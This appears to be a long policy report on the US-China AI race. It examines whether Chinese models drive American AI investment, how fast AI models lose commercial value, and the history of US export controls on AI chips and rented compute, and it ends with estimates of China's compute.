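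Companies mention China far more when they address the government. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that OpenAI's comments on Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every policy proposal, including faster data centre construction and looser copyright rules. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), which examines testimony at congressional hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, finds that industry representatives frequently invoked competition and hostility between countries.

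The reasons companies give investors are probably the better guide to why they spend, because investors can sue over materially false statements. These reasons are not conclusive, because a chief executive who cared about beating China would still have to justify the spending to shareholders as profitable. A stronger test would be to count how often the same companies mention China to each audience in the same months.

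### Do spending plans follow Chinese models?

The timing of the 2025 spending plans gives little support to the idea that Chinese progress prompted them. Microsoft announced its $80 billion plan on 3 January, more than two weeks before DeepSeek released R1. The companies behind Stargate announced their plan the day after R1 came out, which was too soon for them to have designed it in response. Meta published its plan three days later, before most investors had reacted to R1.

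Longer-term data also support this. Epoch AI estimates that sales of AI computing power grew much faster in 2023 than they have since, even though Chinese models have come much closer to the frontier. The 2023 growth followed two American products, ChatGPT and GPT-4, that had shown what language models could do. Fast growth is easier from a small base, so the slowdown does not mean that Chinese competition reduced spending. But the fastest growth came before China had a model that could compete with the best American ones.

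If investors had expected Chinese progress to make Washington or American companies buy more chips, Nvidia's share price should have risen on good news for a Chinese developer. Taboga compared market reactions to R1 and to Kimi K3, a model the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026.

| Change in share price or index | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
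| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| US semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Zhipu AI (China) | Not listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax (China) | Not listed | −17.1% |

DeepSeek's R1 is a poor test of whether rivalry between states drives the spending, because investors learned from it both that China had caught up and that good models might need fewer chips. Kimi K3 is a better one. It ranked third on a widely used index of model performance, but running the index's tests on it cost only 29 percent less than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Investors learned that China had another strong developer, but not that AI needed much less compute. Chip shares still fell, but the largest losses in Taboga's comparison were at Chinese companies that sold similar models, so investors seem to have treated K3 mainly as a new commercial competitor.

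Taboga warns against attributing these changes to the releases. In July 2026 investors were already revaluing chip companies, and the war between the United States and Iran had escalated again. Investors can also be wrong, as when they expected R1 to reduce demand for chips. Nvidia's quarterly revenue instead rose from $44 billion to $82 billion between April 2025 and April 2026.

Share prices are also only indirect evidence about spending plans. In October 2026, three months after K3, Meta slightly raised the bottom of its planned spending range, and Microsoft trimmed its plan because of late deliveries. Neither change looks like a reaction to China, although this comparison misses any increases that companies announced in late July.

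Even a clear increase in spending after a Chinese release would not prove that rivalry between states caused it. According to Taboga's figures, the four leading US developers' share of tokens on OpenRouter fell from 62 percent in January 2026 to 23 percent in July, mostly because use of other developers' models grew faster. A company losing customers to a cheap Chinese model has a commercial reason to respond, as it would if the model came from France. To isolate the effect of rivalry between states, one would have to compare the response to a Chinese model with the response to an equally good one from a friendly country.

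Rivalry could still be driving the spending even without a visible reaction, because equal rivals in the contest model barely respond to small changes. A lasting improvement in relations would be a better test. Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for talks on AI safety, and Amazon and Google forecast higher spending the following month. But an agreement to talk is too small a change to show what the companies would do if the rivalry ended.

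### How fast competitors make a model obsolete

There is much better evidence that AI companies have to respond to each other. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, measured how quickly a model loses commercial value after release. They used archived web pages and OpenRouter's own data to reconstruct weekly sales on the marketplace for 358 model versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026. They estimated revenue from tokens sold and list prices, and measured each model's ability by its benchmark scores.

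A trained model does not wear out, so if it loses customers while its ability and price stay the same, they have probably found something better. Zhang and colleagues found that the typical frontier model lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period, and they estimate that it loses 96 percent over a full year.

To find out where the customers went, they treated each model's market share as its appeal divided by the total appeal of everything on offer:

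share of model i = e^(δi) / D

Here δi measures how attractive model i is, and D is the sum of e^δ over all the models, including free and obscure ones. A model's share can fall because it becomes less attractive or because D rises. To measure D, Zhang and colleagues assumed that δ stays constant for models that are at least 26 weeks old and whose prices haven't changed. If those models' combined share falls from 10 percent to 9 percent, D must have risen by about 11 percent. They then calculated how much each newer model had added to D.

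Newer models from other developers accounted for 84 percent of the share that the average frontier model lost in its first year, and newer models from the same developer accounted for 14 percent. Price cuts on older models accounted for almost nothing. The split depends on the assumptions. When the estimate allowed for customers preferring to stay with the same developer, rivals' models accounted for 79 percent of the loss and the developer's own newer models for about a third, while the old model's gain in appeal offset some of the loss. When D was measured using only models at least a year old, the rivals' figure fell to 53 percent.

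At the rate Zhang and colleagues calculate, a leading developer that stopped releasing models while its competitors continued would lose about 87 percent of its market share in a year. If all the leading developers stopped together, each would lose about 41 percent, because customers would still move to open models, which are assumed to keep improving. Much of the pressure on a developer to release new models therefore comes from its competitors' releases.

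Much of the money spent on new models goes to replacing ones that competitors have made obsolete. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 14 to 24 percent of investment in model versions adds to the total value of those versions. The share is higher for all development spending, because the knowledge, data and methods that a developer carries over to its next model last longer, but no developer publishes how much it spends on these and how much on individual versions.

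This is strong evidence of rivalry between firms, but it has two limits. OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers who can switch models easily, and large companies with long contracts probably move more slowly. The study also measures the value of models, whereas most of the capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta goes on data centres and chips. A data centre can run the next model when the current one becomes obsolete, so that spending depends more on growing demand than on the value of any one model. Paid revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier model's first year, so the typical model still on sale after a year earned only 8 percent less than at the start, despite losing most of its share.

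### Do the companies invest too much?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that companies invest too little in better models, provided their rivals' strategies stay fixed. When a developer improves its model, some of its extra profit comes from competitors, which encourages too much investment. Economists call this business stealing. But customers also get a better model, and the developer cannot charge them for the whole benefit, which encourages too little investment.

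The researchers compare the two effects with a ratio:

profit taken from rivals / customer benefit not captured = (1 − s0 − s) / (1 − s)

Here s is the market share of a leading developer and s0 is the share of free, open and minor models outside the main competition. With s = 0.27 and s0 = 0.19, the ratio is 0.54 / 0.73, or 0.74. For every $100 million of customer benefit that the developer cannot capture, it takes $74 million in profit from its competitors. The remaining $26 million is a gain to others that the developer ignores when deciding how much to invest.

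The formula can never give a ratio above 1 as long as s0 is greater than zero, so its assumptions about demand and pricing guarantee the conclusion that there is too little investment. When Zhang and colleagues tried several other estimates of how sensitive customers are to price, the ratio ranged from 0.15 to 0.89, which still points to the same conclusion.

None of this shows whether the United States and China invest too much. The calculation counts company profits, customer benefits and the cost of compute, but not the security one country may lose when the other gets better AI, or the risk of an accident or a war. In the example above, if an improvement also caused $30 million of such harm, the $26 million gain to others would become a $4 million loss. The calculation also holds rivals' strategies fixed, which is an even bigger limitation for states, because in an arms race each side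 responds to the other. Zhang and colleagues tested a simplified game in which developers respond to each other's releases, and it also pointed to too little investment, but the players were companies selling to customers.

### Is the race a story told to governments?

Critics argue that American companies have promoted the idea of a race because it helps them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as saying that the actual race to AGI is mainly between US companies.

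An article in Transformer, which draws on a study its author co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, traces the argument back several years. In 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition could make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, the head of Scale AI, a defence contractor, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

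AI Now argues that this language attracts government support and makes regulation look like a threat to the national interest. It says companies used the race with China as an argument against a federal privacy law and a package of antitrust reforms in 2022. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win. He argues that the resulting policy fails even by that standard, because any lead it produced would soon disappear. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months.

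Unlike these critics, Späth thinks the contest between the United States and China is real. His title, *The Great AI Game: The Race That Isn't One*, means that other countries are not in the same contest.

The critics show that companies have a motive to exaggerate, but a claim that benefits a company can still be true. Companies also use the race to support opposite policies. Nvidia says America wins by selling chips abroad, while Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip sales to China. The critics have interests too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which the article places among the groups behind the Biden administration's approach to China.

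Evidence about China's actions is more useful than evidence about American motives. The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba have said that they want to build AGI. But Transformer points out that the government's AI Plus policy does not mention AGI and that Beijing has not gathered the country's compute into one national project, as a serious state effort to build AGI would require. China's current five-year plan says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI.

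That could change if both governments come to believe in the race. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, call the race a possible "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it. They say this belief sets off a security dilemma, in which each side's new investment convinces the other that the race is real. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that this is already happening and says the race to AGI appears to be a "self-fulfilling prophecy".

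The contest model gives the same result, because governments that overestimate the prize spend more. Rivalry still drives the spending even if a company's sales pitch led them to overestimate it. But there is still little evidence for this feedback. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said the "race" language in Trump's AI Action Plan had made it harder to argue for safety rules in China. This single remark is not enough to show that American policy has changed what China spends.

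Arbel and Tokson themselves do not expect AI development to stall if governments drop the idea of a race, because companies would still compete. If they are right, that idea affects safety rules and government support more than it affects companies' total investment.

### How rivalry can move private money

Government policy can change a company's decision even when the company pays for everything. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion. It has a 60 percent chance of strong demand, which would bring in $15 billion in today's money, and a 40 percent chance of weak demand, which would bring in $2 billion. The expected return is $9.8 billion, so the company does not build.

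Faster permits could change that. If opening the data centre a year earlier makes its returns worth 10 percent more, the expected return rises to about $10.8 billion and the company builds, at almost no cost to the government. But faster permits help only if permitting is what delays construction, rather than a shortage of transformers or labour.

Light regulation can also lower costs. According to the AI Now Institute, OpenAI has argued that letting developers train on copyrighted material without permission is a matter of national security. If that argument succeeds, developers will save what they would have paid for licences. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters said the United States needed to avoid losing to China, but the ban did not become law. Abiri argues that clear rules often attract investment by reducing uncertainty,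 so removing them may raise spending less than companies suggest.

Government contracts matter much more to specialised contractors than to the largest technology companies. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer. Palantir has won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million in 2022. Amazon, by contrast, plans to spend more than $10 billion on capital projects every three weeks in 2026. Government contracts could matter more to the largest companies if Congress funds the Pentagon's data centre plans.

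The expectation of a government rescue is the hardest influence to detect, because it can affect investment even if the government never pays. AI Now argues that the race makes AI companies look "too strategically important" to fail. In the data centre example, suppose investors believe that if demand is weak, there is a 50% chance the government will sign contracts that raise the return from $2 billion to $6 billion. The expected return then rises from $9.8 billion to $10.6 billion, and the company builds. If demand is strong, taxpayers pay nothing, and the public accounts don't show that the expected rescue influenced the decision.

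US officials have tried to discourage this expectation. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a government guarantee could help finance AI infrastructure, then said the company was not seeking one. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI, since other leading developers would take the place of any that failed. His argument is persuasive if a single company fails, because the United States needs some strong AI companies to stay ahead of China, but not any particular one. It is less persuasive if a fall in demand threatens several at once.

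Borrowing costs could show whether lenders expect the US government to rescue AI companies. If they do, those companies should be able to borrow more cheaply than their finances alone would justify, and the discount should grow when US officials become more worried about China.

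## What do US export controls restrict, and how have they changed?

US export controls restrict China's access to the most powerful AI chips, the memory they use and the machines that make both. Since 19 November 2026 they have also limited how much computing power data centres in other countries can rent to Chinese companies. The controls have become much broader since 2022, but the Trump administration has loosened some of them in return for trade concessions and a share of the revenue.

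### How a control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the export control system. An exporter first looks up its product on a list of controlled items, where advanced AI chips come under entry 3A090, and then checks the destination. China belongs to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, and the chip rules treat Macau the same way. Exporters also check the buyer against BIS's Entity List of companies and institutions, which includes Huawei. They need a licence to sell many more products to those on the list than to other buyers in the same country. Some products need a licence only for a particular use, such as building a supercomputer in China.

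If the sale needs a licence, the exporter applies to BIS, and the outcome depends largely on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse by default. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) reports that some lawyers describe this as "effectively barring" the export. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application. BIS can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy rather than the list of controlled products.

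TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and US rules can cover such foreign-made goods in two ways. They apply if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of a product's value, usually 25 percent for sales to China. Under the foreign direct product rule, they can also cover goods with no American parts if the makers used American technology, software or equipment. BIS extended that rule in 2020 to chips made for Huawei, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so TSMC could no longer make Huawei's chips without permission from the US government.

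### Measuring a chip

BIS scores chips by their total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can do each second. Each step counts as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip is working with. Chips can usually do about twice as many steps when the numbers are half as long, so the score is roughly the same at either length. If the scores differ, the highest one counts.

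Nvidia's H200 can do about 989.5 trillion steps a second with 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or about 15,832.

A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the chip's area in square millimetres. The H200 measures about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. This measure stops companies from getting around the TPP limit by selling several small, powerful chips instead of one large one.

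A data centre chip is in the strictest category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. The H200 is far over the first limit. Weaker chips fall into a second category if their TPP is at least 2,400 and their density is at least 1.6, or if their TPP is at least 1,600 and their density is at least 3.2. Nvidia designed its H20 for China with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just low enough to avoid both categories.

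### The Biden administration's rules

BIS introduced its first China-wide controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 on the rule's measure of processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The rule also covered equipment for making advanced chips and required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make them. The stated purpose was to keep China from using advanced computing for weapons, military planning and human rights abuses. The United States also aimed to hold China back in general. A few weeks earlier, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies, whereas it had previously sought to stay only a couple of generations ahead.

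Nvidia responded by cutting its chips' connection speed to 400 gigabytes a second and selling them in China as the A800 and H800, which could do calculations as fast as the originals.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection speed test and added one for performance density, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. It also required licences for sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated, and to more than 40 other countries through which chips might reach China. BIS said it was closing loopholes and restricting China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023). Nvidia announced the H20 the next month.

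The December 2024 rules targeted China's own chip production. BIS controlled high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of chipmaking equipment. It applied the foreign direct product rule to both, which extended the controls to South Korean memory makers. It also added 140 Chinese organisations to the Entity List. Its stated aim was to make it harder for China to produce advanced chips for weapons and AI.

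BIS published two more rules in Biden's last week in office. One made chip factories responsible for checking who was really behind an order, after chips that TSMC had made for another customer turned up in a Huawei processor. The other, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have created a licensing system for the whole world:

- The United States and 18 close partners could buy chips freely.
- Most other countries would have faced a cap, typically of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Approved data centres could have imported chips outside it.
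- China, Russia and other countries under an arms embargo would have faced a presumption of denial.

The rule also controlled the parameters of the most advanced closed American models. BIS said it wanted to balance US leadership against the risk that hostile actors would use AI for military purposes, cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

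Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The administration said the rule would burden American companies and offend dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Nvidia and several allied governments had also objected.

### Chips as part of a trade deal

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip in China, because the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on unsold stock and cancelled commitments. In July the government said it would grant the licences.

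Export controls had become part of the trade talks with China. China was holding back rare earth magnets that American manufacturers needed, and the United States had responded by restricting chip design software. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS lifted the software restrictions in July after China agreed to license magnet exports again. The H20 chip itself had not changed, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was part of the same deal. The Congressional Research Service also says BIS reportedly held back other measures against China during the tariff negotiations.

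In August the government approved sales of the H20 and a similar AMD chip in exchange for 15 percent of the proceeds. Former officials said the government was trading security decisions for money, and that the United States had previously refused to negotiate with China over export controls.

On 30 September 2025, BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies. Without the rule, a listed company could buy through a new subsidiary. Because of a trade truce that Trump and Xi reached a month later, BIS suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

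Supporters of selling to China also argued on strategic grounds that Chinese developers would keep depending on American chips if they could buy them, while a ban would give the market to Huawei. This argument supports selling chips good enough to compete with Huawei's, but it doesn't justify charging 15 percent.

### The H200 rule of January 2026

In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to China if the US government received a 25 percent cut. The Bureau of Industry and Security put the licensing part into effect on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which moved some chips for buyers in China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

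| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) | Review policy for buyers in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The H200 has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20, so this was a much larger concession than the one in 2025. The limits are also just high enough to include AMD's MI325X.

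An exporter also has to meet several conditions:

- The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.
- Exports must not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for American customers.
- Total shipments of the chip to China and Macau must not exceed half the number shipped for use in the United States. If American customers have received a million H200s, Chinese customers can get up to 500,000.
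- The buyer must screen its own customers to keep out unauthorised remote users, and the exporter must list any remote users from China and seven other places.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips in the United States before they leave.

BIS said its reason was to protect US technological superiority. The supply conditions fit that aim because they keep China from getting chips that American companies are waiting for. But the cap rises with American sales, so it limits China's purchases only relative to America's.

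The laboratory test also helps the government collect its 25 percent. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan and could otherwise ship them straight to China, but the test must take place in the United States, so the chips have to enter the country first. Those bound for China then incur the 25 percent import tariff that Trump imposed on chips of this kind on 14 January. Chips for American data centres and most other domestic uses are exempt.

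It is unclear whether this arrangement is legal. The Congressional Research Service points out that US law bans fees "in connection with" export licences and that the Constitution bans taxes on exports. The tariff also relies on a power to adjust imports that threaten national security, but these chips might never enter the country if the government did not require it. The administration can answer that it is taxing imports, and that a chip made in America would not be subject to the tariff. The question may never reach a court, because the companies that pay could lose their licences if they sued and won.

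The January rule left a presumption of denial in place for Chinese-owned companies outside China. BIS would therefore review H200 sales to a company in Beijing case by case, but would probably refuse sales to its subsidiary in Singapore. BIS addressed Chinese-owned companies abroad again in guidance it issued in May 2026. Under these rules, the need for a licence depends on where a buyer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, so registering a subsidiary in another country does not remove it.

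### The remote access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could still rent access to chips abroad that they could not import. BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited such rentals, but the Trump administration never enforced it.

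The Bureau of Industry and Security published a new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Its stated aim is to stop companies from China and other embargoed countries from using American chips abroad "to train advanced SI models", where SI means "super intelligence". According to the rule, such models could support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

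The rule controls advanced chips and does not treat renting out compute as an export. Anyone who exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. In US export law, knowing includes being aware that something is highly likely. A data centre that already has the chips also needs a licence if it starts providing "significant" compute to such companies.

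"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 757 H200s (12,000,000 / 15,832), or 333 of Nvidia's newer B200s. The 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3 came to about 32 million TPP, so the company could not have rented that cluster abroad unless the data centre got a licence. With 757 chips of the same speed, training V3 would have taken about five months instead of two. The limit therefore prevents a Chinese company from renting enough chips to train today's largest models, but not a model like V3.

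A company might try to get around the limit by renting from several data centres. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unconnected data centres are counted separately, but splitting a training run between them would be much harder. The rule also covers foreign-made servers that contain an American chip, however small a part of the server the chip is.

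BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, because it considers them less of a threat. ByteDance could keep renting chips abroad to pick videos for TikTok users. But the same chips can train other models, so the exemption works only if data centres can tell what their customers are using the chips for.

The other main change is that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, countries that BIS considers to have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" to China. The commerce secretary can add more countries. Companies headquartered in the United States, and their subsidiaries, can still receive chips in these countries without a licence. In return, the government must receive monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*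 (Stan, 2026).

The two requirements work separately, as these examples show:

| What happens | Is a licence needed? |
|---|---|
| Microsoft imports 10,000 H200s into Malaysia for American and Malaysian customers | No, but reports are |
| A Malaysian company imports the same chips for the same customers | Yes, because of the destination |
| A Norwegian data centre rents 500 H200s to a Beijing AI company (7.9 million TPP) | No |
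| A Norwegian data centre rents 1,000 H200s to a Beijing AI company (15.8 million TPP) | Yes, because of the customer |
| Microsoft rents 1,000 H200s in Malaysia to a Beijing AI company | Yes, because of the customer |

The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage in Southeast Asia, since local competitors have to wait for permission to buy the same chips.

The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to order chips through front companies. Since January 2025, factories have had to presume that any processor made with 16- or 14-nanometre technology or better is a restricted AI chip. There were three ways to overcome this presumption: the US government could have approved or authorised the designer, the factory could verify the chip itself, or an approved packaging company could confirm that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion). 이 (2026),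 in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* in South Korea's Electronic Times, reports that the November rule leaves only the first route open to designers that are based, or have a parent company, in the five added countries or in countries of concern such as China and Russia. The fear was that Chinese investors would set up a design company in Southeast Asia, have a Korean or Taiwanese factory make an AI chip in pieces small enough to stay under the transistor limit, and join them afterwards. Small, honest designers in those countries also lose the two easier routes.

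Data centres that were already providing significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Some shipments already in transit got a 30-day grace period. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and BIS may then revise it. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

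How strict the rule is in practice will depend on licensing. BIS will review applications from data centres with Chinese customers case by case, with no presumption of denial. Officials could refuse every large rental or approve most of them, and they could change their approach during the next round of trade talks without rewriting the rule.

The rule's origins suggest that it involved more than export policy. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule that another agency wrote. The Treasury had led trade talks with China the year before. Politics in Washington had also shifted. A week earlier, Jensen Huang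 had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after admitting an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips.

The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model parameters. Morrison Foerster notes that the new rule kept one important part of the old one, the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

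### Chipmaking equipment and the allies

Chip controls would lose much of their effect if China could make equally good chips itself. *Export Control Loopholes* (McGuire, 2025), testimony by a former White House official, calls controls on chips and chipmaking equipment one of the most powerful tools the United States has in its technological competition with China. But the United States needs the cooperation of the Netherlands and Japan to control the equipment, because some of the most important machines come from those countries.

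The Dutch company ASML has never been able to sell its most advanced lithography machines in China, because the Dutch government has withheld permission since 2019 under American pressure. ASML's next-best machines, which use deep ultraviolet light, can also make fairly advanced chips if a factory prints each layer in several passes. After talks with Washington, Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's better deep ultraviolet machines that September. The Dutch extended their controls to two older models a year later.

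The US rules of December 2024 exempted equipment shipped from countries with similar controls, including Japan and the Netherlands. The United States could instead have used the foreign direct product rule to force both countries to tighten their controls further.

The allies' controls are still narrower than the American ones. The Dutch and Japanese governments mostly control specific machines, whereas the United States also blocks sales of less advanced equipment to particular Chinese factories and stops Americans from servicing machines there. If an American company cannot sell an etching machine to one of those factories, a Japanese competitor may be able to. In 2025 the House Select Committee on China found that Chinese firms had bought $38 billion worth of equipment in a year from the five largest American, Dutch and Japanese makers, 66 percent more than in 2022, according to GuruFocus'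 *U.S. Eyes New Chip Export Limits After $38 Billion China Sales Surge*. Some of that equipment was for making ordinary chips that nobody is trying to restrict. China accounted for almost 39 percent of the five companies' revenue, so they stand to lose a lot from tighter rules, which helps explain why their governments have been cautious.

### Bills before Congress

Many members of Congress want to make the controls stricter and harder for a president to trade away. H.R. 6875 would ban licences for certain chips to China and other "countries of concern" unless Congress passed a law approving each one. Currently, the president can approve sales unless Congress passes a law to stop him. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over rented compute, so it would no longer have to rely on controlling the chips.

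In February 2026, the chairmen of two House committees urged the administration to close gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment (Reuters, *US lawmakers push for tighter curbs on China's access to chipmaking tools*, 2026). H.R. 8170, which was before the House in April (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), calls for a presumption of denial on equipment for China's most important chip factories and for licences to service the machines they already have. It would also require a report on diplomacy within 120 days, since such controls would work poorly without US allies' participation.

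Similar proposals have failed before. In late 2025 the Senate's version of the annual defence bill required chipmakers to serve American customers before Chinese ones, but negotiators removed it from the final law. Trump's January rule then adopted a weaker form of the requirement as a condition for H200 licences.

Stricter chip controls were again under discussion for inclusion in the defence bill on 3 December 2026. The November rule may have weakened the case for new legislation by dealing with remote access. But a later administration, or the current one in a trade negotiation, could undo the rule as easily as Trump repealed Biden's rule.

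## How far have the controls limited China's compute?

US export controls have probably cut the compute China can install at home by about half or more. The estimate is rough because nobody can count smuggled chips directly. Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips that they buy under licence, smuggle or rent abroad. Their best models are still only months behind American ones.

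### Counting in H100s

Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do each second by the number Nvidia's H100 can do. Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as about 0.76 of an H100, Nvidia's H20 as 0.15 and its B300 as 2.5.

The measure leaves out software and memory. The H20 reads its memory faster than an H100 does, so it is much better at running chatbots than its score of 0.15 suggests.

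| Source of compute | Rough estimate for 2026, in H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed US chips | From very little to about 1 million | Limit on H200 sales |
| Smuggled chips | 220,000 to 550,000 | Value of servers in trade statistics |
| Chips rented abroad | Unknown | Cloud companies do not publish figures |
| Huawei's own chips | 880,000 | Supply of memory |

### Licensed chips

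Analysts think Nvidia sold about a million H20s in China in 2024, equivalent to only about 150,000 H100s. The H200, which Chinese companies have been able to buy under licence since January 2026, counts as a full H100 because it has the same processor with better memory.

The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. But under the January rule's 50 percent cap, exporting that many would require six million H200s in the United States. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company had shipped four million chips of the generation that includes the H100 and H200. If half of those were H200s for American customers, the cap would let China buy one million.

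Actual sales may be far lower. In February 2026 Nvidia told investors that it had not yet earned anything from H200s in China and did not know whether Beijing would let them in.

### Smuggled chips

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the highest estimate of smuggling, with more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ending up in China. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would power roughly 1.1 million of them. If the chips were mostly newer ones, which do more work per watt, they would equal about 2 million H100s. Either figure is more than Huawei will produce in 2026, although the smuggled chips would have arrived over several years.

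SemiAnalysis bases the 1.5 gigawatts on private data, but it also argues from public trade statistics. Taiwan records where its exported servers are going, while China records where its imported servers were made, so a server that travels from Taiwan through Malaysia to China counts as a Taiwanese export to Malaysia and a Chinese import from Taiwan. According to Nanos and colleagues, the value of servers that China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan records exporting to China. Most of these servers must therefore arrive through other countries.

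These servers are not necessarily contraband, because the same customs category includes general-purpose servers, which Chinese companies can buy without a US licence. Licensed H200s would also widen the gap, because they have to pass through the United States for testing. The ratio is so high partly because Taiwan ships so little directly to China. If $100 million worth of servers went straight to China and $7.4 billion worth went through other countries, China's recorded imports from Taiwan would be 75 times Taiwan's recorded exports to China.

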